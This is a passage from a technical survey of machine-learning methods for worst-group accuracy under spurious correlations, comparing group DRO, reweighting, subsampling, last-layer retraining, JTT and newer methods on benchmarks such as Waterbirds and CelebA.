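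| | Group accuracies | Lowest | Gap | Group-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95%, 90%, 70% | 70% | 25 points | 85.0% |
| Better groups lowered | 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 0 points | 70.0% |
| Better groups raised | 99%, 97%, 70% | 70% | 29 points | 88.7% |
| Worst group raised by one point, others lowered | 75%, 75%, 71% | 71% | 4 points | 73.7% |

The second model has the smallest gap of the four, although it is no better than the starting point for any group and much worse for two. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. When developers equalise recall in this way, the better-off groups have more missed cases and the worse-off group gains nothing. Levelling down does not improve worst-group accuracy, because lowering accuracy for the better-off groups cannot raise the minimum.

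However, worst-group accuracy also doesn't penalize losses in groups that stay above the minimum. It ranks the fourth model best, even though two groups lost 15 and 20 points while the remaining group gained only one. The third model improves two groups without making any group worse, but this doesn't raise its worst-group accuracy.

An improvement in any group raises group-balanced accuracy, which weights all groups equally, however rare they are. It is less noisy than worst-group accuracy because it averages the errors of several estimates. But gains in one group can hide losses in another. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, standard training had a group-balanced accuracy of 86.9% on CelebA but a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%.

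Another approach is to rule out unnecessary harm. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) gives the usual definitions. One model Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every group and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if improving its performance on one group would require worsening it on another. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) selects the Pareto-optimal classifier with the lowest risk (expected loss) on its worst group.

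If the four models in the table were the only options, the Pareto condition would eliminate the first two, because the third is at least as good on every group. The minimax rule would then select the fourth, despite its large losses in the better groups. Pareto optimality rules out harm that benefits nobody, but it doesn't limit how much one group can lose for a small gain in another.

With two groups, the Pareto-optimal classifier with the smallest gap in risk also has the lowest worst-group risk, because any Pareto-optimal alternative with a lower risk on the better group must have a higher risk on the worse one. With three groups, the two criteria can select different classifiers. If one model's group accuracies are 95%, 85% and 80%, and another's are 88%, 87% and 78%, neither dominates the other. The second has a smaller gap (10 points instead of 15) but lower worst-group accuracy.

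Some accuracy gaps between groups cannot be closed without harming one of the groups. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) considers groups with different amounts of noise, meaning error that remains even with unlimited data. If blurred scans limit one group to 80% accuracy while another can reach 95%, equality requires making the classifier less accurate on the second group. The paper therefore chooses the Pareto-optimal classifier with the smallest gap, even if that gap is not zero.

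Noise causes a related problem, because once the noisiest group reaches its maximum accuracy, improvements in other groups cannot raise the score. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so a classifier that recognised every digit would score only about 75%. The best worst-group accuracy in the table above, 73.6%, is close to that maximum.

### One headline number or several

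The main argument for keeping worst-group accuracy as the headline number is still that it gives a lower bound on accuracy when developers do not know which groups will be common in use. When groups combine class and attribute, it also limits both kinds of error. A model that labelled none of the 1,000 men blond would be 98% accurate on men as a whole, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. A model that labelled all of them blond would also score 0%. Keeping the metric also provides continuity, since most published results use it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses it as the primary metric on four of five benchmarks and uses AUROC on the fifth, a collection of skin-lesion images.

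Reporting several metrics matters most when some errors are more harmful than others or when people will act on the model's confidence scores. Both are common in medicine. Yang and colleagues also point out that making a model robust to shifts can lower its overall accuracy on data like the training data, and some users may reasonably care more about that accuracy.

Many papers already report other measures alongside worst-group accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes average group accuracy. *Inference Dynamics* adds accuracy on examples where the misleading clue is right, which shows whether a correction has damaged predictions that were already good.

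For a task with two classes, a simple remedy is to publish every group's accuracy and size. A reader can then calculate the minimum, the gap, the group-balanced accuracy and the precision for each value of the attribute, and recalculate the average and the precision for another mix of groups. This takes only four accuracies and four counts on Waterbirds or CelebA. Tasks with more classes also need a record of which classes the model confuses. Calibration and AUROC have to be reported separately, because they depend on the model's scores as well as its final answers.

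## Training for the worst group when group labels are known

If every training example has a group label, a developer can train a model directly for the group on which it does worst. Group DRO, the best-known method of this kind, did little better than standard training on CelebA and MultiNLI when Sagawa and colleagues first ran it with the usual settings. The reason is how large networks fit rare examples.

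### Why standard training fails on rare groups

A large network has enough parameters to fit every training example, including the rare ones. The standard CelebA model fitted its training set almost perfectly but still misclassified most of its worst group in the test set, so it failed to generalise to that group. The network learns a rule that works for the large groups and memorises the exceptions using details that do not recur in new photographs.

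Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this with a toy model. The class y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1, and they agree in most training examples. Each input has three parts:

- a core feature, which equals y plus random noise;
- a spurious feature, which equals a plus much less noise;
- N noise features, which carry no information about y or a.

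When N is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular. A linear classifier in the toy model can therefore memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights, which corrects its answer on that example and barely changes the others. Each memorised example makes the weights larger. Unregularised logistic regression tends towards the classifier with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data with a fixed margin, so it tends to learn a rule that requires memorising few examples.

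Suppose the attribute disagrees with the class in 300 of 3,000 training examples. The noise in the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature has almost no noise. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise the 300 exceptions. One that relies on the core feature misclassifies the 15.9% of examples where the noise outweighs the signal, so it has to memorise about 476. The spurious rule therefore needs less memorising, but it fails on nearly every new example from the minority groups.

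In a more extreme version, where at most one example in 2,001 breaks the correlation, the paper proves that a classifier with enough noise features misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. A classifier trained without noise features, and with examples weighted so that all groups count equally, misclassifies less than a quarter of that group.

Real networks behaved similarly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA, again giving each group equal total weight. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and reached 74.4% accuracy on its worst test group. The wide networks fitted all of it but scored below 40% on their worst group, although their average accuracy was higher.

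Small networks trained without the group weights also did badly on the worst group, because when a network cannot fit every example, its average loss is lowest if the errors fall on the rare ones. Relying on the spurious feature can also improve predictions on data like the training data, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between this reliance and the test loss on such data. Training for the worst group is therefore likely to reduce average accuracy somewhat.

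### How group DRO works

Let L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) be the average training losses of the m groups for a model with parameters θ. Standard training minimises the average over all examples, in which a group's loss counts in proportion to its size. Group DRO instead solves

minimise over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ).

Because the worst mixture of groups is always a single group, this is the same problem as

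minimise over θ, the maximum over q: q₁L₁(θ) + … + qₘLₘ(θ),

where the weights q are non-negative and add up to 1. The second form leads to a practical algorithm, which starts from equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a group g at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
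3. Move the parameters θ against the gradient of ℓ, by a step of size η_θ × q_g.

The constants η_q and η_θ control how fast the weights and the parameters change, respectively. Suppose there are four groups with weights of 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. The algorithm multiplies that group's weight by exp(0.1 × 2), or 1.221, which raises it to 0.305. The four weights now add up to 1.055, so the algorithm rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each of the others. The parameter step then uses the new weight, 0.289. If the loss had been 0.05, the group's weight would have risen only to 0.251.

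These small changes accumulate. If the loss stayed at 2 for waterbirds on land and at 0.1 for the other groups, ten draws from each group would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.69. Once the model improves on that group, its weight stops growing relative to the others.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, could be unstable. They prove that, with convex losses, the expected error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. In practice they use batches of examples, and the running time is within 5% of that of standard training.

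### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

A network that fits every training example has a training loss close to zero on every group, including the worst one, so group DRO has almost nothing to improve. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for standard training and then for group DRO.

| Standard training → group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
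| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | |
| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues found that, with the usual settings, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds, less than a point on MultiNLI and nothing on CelebA. They nevertheless describe the overall result as no improvement.

They then tried two ways to keep the networks from fitting every training example. The first was to increase the penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI. The second was to stop training early, after one pass through the training data instead of 300 for Waterbirds, one instead of 50 for CelebA, and three instead of 20 for MultiNLI.

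Regularisation alone made standard training less accurate on the rare image groups. With the strong penalty, the standard Waterbirds model correctly classified only 35.7% of the *training* examples in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Neither model could fit every training example, and the two objectives led to different errors. Because the penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, group DRO's better fit to the rare group carried over to new images.

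With early stopping, group DRO had an average accuracy of 93.2% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 81.4% on MultiNLI. Standard training with the usual settings was 4.1, 3.0 and 1.1 points higher.

Small groups still generalised less well. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an adjustment, so that training minimises the largest value of

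L_g(θ) + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the developer chooses on validation data. The best value for Waterbirds was 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training keeps working on the smaller group until its loss is well below the larger group's.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. When C was 4, the Waterbirds model overcompensated and lost accuracy on the large groups.

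### Reweighting, and when it matches group DRO

A simpler method gives each example a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. One can multiply the losses by these weights or, as in upweighting, draw examples from every group equally often. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

The shape of the losses determines whether fixed weights can reach the same solution as group DRO. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ. The first group's loss is θ², and the second group's is (1 − θ)² + 0.5, because its examples are noisier. Equal weights give θ = 0.5, where the losses are 0.25 and 0.75. Group DRO gives θ = 0.75, where both losses are 0.5625. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 would also give θ = 0.75, but they can't be worked out from the group sizes.

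Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist when the losses are convex functions of the parameters and some technical conditions hold. Finding the weights requires solving the group DRO problem first, so reweighting isn't an easier way to solve it.

The losses of a neural network are not convex in its parameters, so there may be no weights for which minimizing the weighted average loss also minimizes the worst loss. The 2019 paper gives a counterexample with two training points. One model has a loss of 0.6 on both points, while two specialised models each have a low loss on one point and a loss of 1.0 on the other. Suppose the low loss is 0.1. With equal weights, each specialist has an average loss of 0.55, which is below 0.6, and with unequal weights one of them has an even lower average. Minimizing the weighted average therefore never selects the first model, although its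 worst loss is 0.6 rather than 1.0. This could not happen if the losses were convex, because a model halfway between the two specialists would then have a loss of at most 0.55 on both points.

Sagawa and colleagues then compared standard training, upweighting and group DRO. They tuned the penalty and stopping point for all three methods, and also the group adjustment for group DRO. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

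| Worst group / average | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7 / 97.0 | 47.8 / 94.9 | 66.4 / 82.8 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 / 95.1 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 64.8 / 81.2 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

On the two image sets, upweighting achieved most of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy, and on Waterbirds it lowered average accuracy by less (1.9 points instead of 3.5). On MultiNLI, it had lower average and worst-group accuracy than standard training. The paper's explanation is that upweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. An entailment with a negation word counted 44 times as much as one without, even after the model had learned to handle it, whereas group DRO would have shifted weight to other groups.

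That failure may be partly due to the particular set-up. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites later results from Yang and colleagues in which resampling reached 72.3% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.8% for standard training and 76.0% for group DRO. MultiNLI's three classes are almost the same size, so balancing the classes alone could hardly have produced this gain.

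Reweighting has the same weakness as group DRO when a network can fit every training example. If every loss is close to zero, multiplying some of them by 62 changes little. In the toy model, unregularised logistic regression learns exactly the same classifier with or without the weights.

### Why throwing data away can help

Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This leaves 4 × 56 = 224 training images in Waterbirds (4.7% of the original set) and 5,548 in CelebA (3.4%).

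In the toy example above, the 300 exceptions form two groups of 150, and subsampling keeps 150 examples from each of the four groups. Of these 600 examples, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature still has to memorise 300. One that relies on the core feature has to memorise only about 95, so it now has the smaller weights. Reweighting cannot have this effect because it removes no examples, so the classifier still has to fit them all.

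Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a large network on subsampled CelebA data and reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. Their best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, reached 74.4% and 88.7%. Larger networks did better on both measures after subsampling, but worse on the worst group with reweighting.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation. It studies classifiers that put the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With a single feature, the boundary lies halfway between the two closest examples from opposite classes.

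A larger sample from a normal distribution usually has more extreme examples. The largest of 100 standard normal values averages about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 averages about 3.9. So if one class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, the large class reaches further towards the small one, and the boundary shifts towards the small class by about 0.7 standard deviations. Cutting the large class to 100 examples removes the shift on average. If the values came from a uniform distribution, both samples would reach almost to its fixed ends, and discarding data would not help.

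When the groups within each class differ in size, the same effect tilts the decision boundary, so the classifier relies partly on the spurious feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling then gives a lower worst-group error with high probability, as long as the extremes of the large groups extend far enough beyond those of the small ones.

A linear classifier trained on features from already trained networks had higher worst-group accuracy when it used a balanced subsample instead of all the data. Accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Most of the gain remained when the 2,048 features were reduced to four combinations that captured about 99% of the variation.

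The theory explains the direction of these results better than their size. In the one-feature case with 10,000 and 100 examples, it predicts that standard training would have an error of roughly 0.01% to 1% on the small class, far too low to account for the failures on CelebA. As evidence that the theory applies, the paper shows that the Waterbirds features do not look uniform, but this is a weak test because few real features would look uniform.

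Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95% to 91% with subsampling. On Waterbirds it rose from 89% to 93%, apparently because the test set is balanced, with half the birds in the wrong habitat. It would probably fall if the groups were weighted by their training proportions. Idrissi and colleagues' comparison of subsampling with other ways of balancing data is relevant to how useful group labels are.

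### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer is a linear classifier that combines the features the earlier layers compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a network that relies on backgrounds has failed to learn the features of birds or has learned them but given them too little weight.

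Researchers built several training sets in the style of Waterbirds and tested each trained network on two sets of pictures, one with the usual backgrounds and one with the birds on a plain grey background.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

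With the background removed, all three networks did almost equally well. Even the network trained without any images of birds in the wrong habitat could distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, so the background must have been overriding information the network already had.

These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so their bird features might have come from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test with networks that had not been pretrained, using pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1 and served as the spurious attribute, while the bottom half determined the class. When the digit always matched the class in training, the network scored 0% on pictures where the two did not match. A linear classifier fitted to its features could still recover the class well when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but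 less well when it showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1.

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), turns this finding into a training procedure. The developer first trains a network in the standard way on all the training data, then discards its last layer. The developer then draws equal numbers of examples from each group of the validation set and fits a new last layer to their features by logistic regression. A penalty drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and its strength is the only setting that needs tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

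The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset has 532 pictures. Fitting the layer takes very little computing, whereas group DRO usually requires training the whole network several times to find good settings. The table shows the results Kirichenko and colleagues report, some of which come from earlier papers.

| Worst group / average | Standard training | Subsampling | Group DRO | DFR |
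|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 89.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 85.6 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 68.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

DFR's worst-group accuracy was within about 1.5 points of group DRO's on three of the four datasets and three points lower on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was lower than that of standard training by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments.

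The comparison with group DRO is slightly uneven because the two methods use the validation set differently. DFR needs no group labels in the training set, but it trains on the validation set, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. On Waterbirds, this gives DFR 133 additional images of waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 images in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly every method in this field uses labelled validation data, and that a developer who has such data should learn from it.

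Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied why the second stage helps. They tested the hypothesis that the features of each class shrink to a single point during training, which would bias the original last layer towards the large groups, but found no sign of this within the usual training time. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in the training and held-out sets from 0.05 to 1. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Retraining on held-out data with a given ratio reached about the same worst-group accuracy as standard training on data with that ratio. The benefit of DFR therefore comes mainly from balanced data, and the advantage of refitting only the last layer is that a small balanced set is enough.

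Balancing the groups exactly does not always give the best worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw it fall as the groups approached equal size. This fits the earlier result on convex losses. Logistic regression on fixed features is a convex problem, so some set of weights should match group DRO for the last layer, but it need not weight the groups equally.

Retraining the last layer also cannot restore information that the earlier layers have lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They instead fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

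A test by Kirichenko and colleagues shows a similar limit. An ordinary ImageNet network classified 21.4% of pictures by shape rather than texture when the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

### The best scores by 2026

Several recent methods add terms to the group DRO objective. SCER, from Park and colleagues, computes the mean feature vector of each group at the network's last layer. The difference between the means for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a spurious direction, because only the background differs. The difference between the means for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. SCER minimises the worst-group loss while penalising last-layer weights that align with the spurious direction and rewarding those that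 align with the core direction.

The table compares it with group DRO, LISA and PDE, which also use group labels. Many of the baseline figures come from earlier papers.

| Worst group / average | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 / 84.1 | 62.6 / 95.1 | 82.6 / 91.3 | 66.8 / 80.9 | 63.7 / 85.4 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 / 88.8 | 89.0 / 91.4 | 85.6 / 91.0 | 76.0 / 81.1 | 70.6 / 81.8 |
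| LISA | 88.7 / 92.8 | 86.3 / 92.6 | 84.1 / 89.5 | 73.3 / 80.3 | 73.7 / 82.7 |
| PDE | 90.3 / 92.4 | 91.0 / 92.4 | 78.1 / 87.4 | 65.8 / 69.1 | 71.5 / 86.3 |
| SCER | 91.2 / 92.1 | 91.4 / 92.7 | 86.7 / 91.6 | 76.8 / 80.4 | 74.0 / 81.7 |

SCER has the highest worst-group accuracy in every column, but mostly by small margins. It leads group DRO by 12.6 points on Waterbirds, but that lead depends on an unusually weak baseline, since group DRO reached 91.4% there in 2019. On CelebA, it leads group DRO by 2.4 points, a difference of about four photographs of blond men. On MultiNLI, its 76.8% is slightly below the 77.7% that group DRO reached in 2019, although the two results come from different experiments.

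Compared with standard training, SCER's average accuracy was 2.4 points lower on CelebA, 0.5 lower on MultiNLI, 3.7 lower on CivilComments and slightly higher on MetaShift. The Waterbirds averages seem to come from the balanced test set, so they do not show how much average accuracy SCER loses on data like the training data.

The gains were larger under harder conditions. On a version of Colored MNIST where the colour matched the class 99% of the time, SCER reached 56.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 38.7% for group DRO. When one group was missing from training, SCER reached 59.6% and group DRO reached 44.1%.

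Other papers from 2026 still list the older methods among the best on the original benchmarks. In *SAGE*'s comparison, which omits SCER, DFR leads on Waterbirds with 92.9% and group DRO leads on CelebA with 88.9%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) repeats the 2019 scores for the two image datasets but appears to have swapped group DRO's results on MultiNLI and CivilComments, so its 77.7% on CivilComments is not reliable evidence of a record.

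All these benchmarks have at least dozens of labelled examples in their smallest training group, and many real data sets have fewer. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reduced four image data sets to 800 training and 200 validation images each, leaving eight training images and two validation images in the smallest group. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better here than group DRO and DFR. The most consistent of them adds edited versions of the training images and needs no group labels. With two validation images, measured accuracy on the smallest group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it very hard to choose the penalty or stopping point that group DRO depends on.

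## Training and choosing models when group labels are missing

Group labels take a lot of work to collect. For CivilComments, someone has to read each comment and record which of eight identities it mentions. Developers can use these labels in training, as group DRO does, in model selection, and in the final test. In model selection, they compare settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Many methods that need no group labels in training still rely on them for this step. Leaving the training set unlabelled avoids most of the work, because validation sets are usually much smaller, but developers still have to know which attribute to label. All the scores below come from test sets with group labels.

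### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of one model as a substitute for group labels in training a second. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a model in the standard way for a limited number of passes, T, through the training data. Then list the training examples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a new model in the standard way on data in which each listed example appears λ times and every other example once.

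T has to be limited because a network that fits every training example leaves the list empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. With λ = 1, the method reduces to standard training.

The method assumes that a briefly trained model mostly follows the spurious attribute. Suppose the attribute agrees with the class in a share ρ of the training examples, and the model's answer follows the attribute in all but a share ε of cases. The model is then wrong on a share ε of the examples where attribute and class agree, and on a share 1 − ε of the others. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses Bayes' rule to derive the share of minority examples among the errors:

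(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

When ρ is 0.95, minority examples are 5% of the data. They make up 72% of the errors if ε is 0.02, but only 17% if ε is 0.2.

After JTT had made its list of Waterbirds pictures, Liu and colleagues used the group labels to check which groups the listed pictures came from. Their published percentages imply that the list had about 260 pictures. The last column shows what the makeup of the training data would be if each listed picture appeared 50 times.

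| | Training set | Error list | Share of training data with λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | about 49 | 14% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | about 69 | 20% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | about 136 | 44% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | about 4 | 21% |

In the original data, 1.6% of the birds on land are waterbirds. The repetitions would raise this share to about 40%, so the background would be a much weaker clue.

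More than half of the listed pictures show waterbirds on water, where the background is a correct clue. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Taking them off the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing every listed picture with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore works partly by balancing the classes, and it hardly matters which pictures from a group get the extra weight.

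The next table gives the results on four benchmarks. It includes CVaR DRO, another method that needs no group labels in training. For all four methods, Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

| Worst group / average | Standard training | CVaR DRO | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 75.9 / 96.0 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
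| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 64.4 / 82.5 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 68.0 / 82.0 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 60.5 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. It closed only 48% on MultiNLI, where the error list was barely selective, since the worst group (neutral pairs with a negation word) made up 2.2% of the list and 1.0% of the training data. On CivilComments it closed 95%, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the classes does about as well.

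The validation labels were essential. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. But a small number of labels was enough. JTT still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 pictures, about 13 of them waterbirds on land if the groups kept their proportions) and 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set, or 993 pictures.

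### Losses, environments and clusters

CVaR DRO minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least α of the training examples can have a higher average loss than this, so minimising CVaR limits the training loss of every such group without needing group labels.

However, the examples with the highest losses may not belong to a rare group. If 1% of the training labels are wrong, a model that has learned the task well will have its highest losses on those examples, and CVaR DRO at level 1% will concentrate on them. On CelebA, the best α was 0.852%, exactly the share of blond men, yet CVaR DRO gave extra weight to only 13% of the blond men, compared with nearly 95% for JTT.

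CVaR DRO also picks its examples again at every step, whereas JTT picks its list only once. Liu and colleagues tested this difference by updating JTT's list during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.1% with an update every 20 passes and 88.6% with an update every 50.

Environment inference (EIIL, 2021) also starts from a trained model that presumably relies on a spurious attribute. It looks for a way to split the training data in two so that the relation between the model's output and the class differs as much as possible across the two parts. If the model relies on backgrounds, such a split would put birds in their usual habitat in one part and all other birds in the other. A second model then has to learn a rule that works in both parts. GEORGE (2020) instead clusters the features of a standard network and trains a model to perform better on the worst-performing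 cluster.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent methods come much closer to group DRO with fewer labels, though some get more help from the validation data than their papers suggest.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, compute the average feature vector of each class. They treat an example as a minority example if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. For each class, they average the centres of the majority and the minority with equal weight to estimate where the class would be centred without the spurious correlation. They then rescale the features to bring examples closer to that point and retrain the classifier on both majority and minority examples.

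Their theory shows when this works. Suppose each example has a core feature y, equal to +1 or −1, and a spurious feature B × a, where a equals y with probability ρ. The average for class y is then y on the core feature and (2ρ − 1)By on the spurious one. If one ignores noise, a minority example lies closer to the wrong average when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

B has to exceed about 1.05 when ρ = 0.95 and about 2.2 when ρ = 0.6, so the method can miss a weaker correlation.

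Li and colleagues list their method as using no group labels in training or validation. However, they learn the rescaling on the validation set, which in Waterbirds has balanced habitats and therefore a much larger share of waterbirds on land (about 11%) than the training set. The method never sees the group labels, but on this benchmark it benefits from a validation set that was balanced using knowledge of the groups. The same comparison lists JTT as using no group labels in validation, although its 86.7% worst-group accuracy depended on them.

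*Discovering Latent Groups* (June 2026) builds the inferred groups into the classifier. It splits each class into an easy part, which the model classifies correctly, and a hard part, gives each part its own output, and repeats this for up to three rounds. It chooses settings using the lowest accuracy among the inferred groups in the validation data. The hard parts contained 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of blond men.

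They are still far from pure. The easy part for blond people contained only 74.2% of the blond women. If the same rates held in the training set and the remaining blond women all went to the hard part, they would outnumber the blond men there by nearly six to one.

*SAGE* (September 2026) clusters the training pictures within each class by their features in a pretrained network. It adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw pictures from each cluster, then generates as many new pictures as the training set contains, favouring the rare clusters. It trains a model on both sets and retrains the last layer on further generated pictures, with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters. It needs no group labels, but it depends on what the pretrained network and the generator learned from other data.

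The table compares these methods by worst-group accuracy. It uses the scores listed in *Discovering Latent Groups* for EIIL, GEORGE and *ExMap*. *ExMap* clusters maps of the image regions a model relies on.

| | Group labels used before testing | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| EIIL | validation | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| JTT | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
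| JTT, chosen by average accuracy | none | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| *ExMap* | none | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | none, but learns from balanced validation pictures on Waterbirds | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| *Discovering Latent Groups* | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| *SAGE* | none | 89.5% | 85.7% |

CelebA is the better guide to how methods perform without group labels, because its validation set has the same skew as its training set. The best such method is 2.8 points behind group DRO there, a gap of about five of the 180 blond men in the test set. In 2021, JTT without group labels for validation was 48 points behind.

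### What balancing and tuning achieve

Any gain from these methods should be judged against simpler methods with the same tuning. Idrissi and colleagues made this comparison for JTT, group DRO, standard training and four ways of balancing the data. Class reweighting draws examples from every class equally often, and class subsampling cuts every class to the size of the smallest. Group reweighting and group subsampling do the same with groups.

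All seven methods were tuned the same way on each of the four datasets, with 50 random combinations of settings, five training runs for each, and selection by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
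| JTT | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
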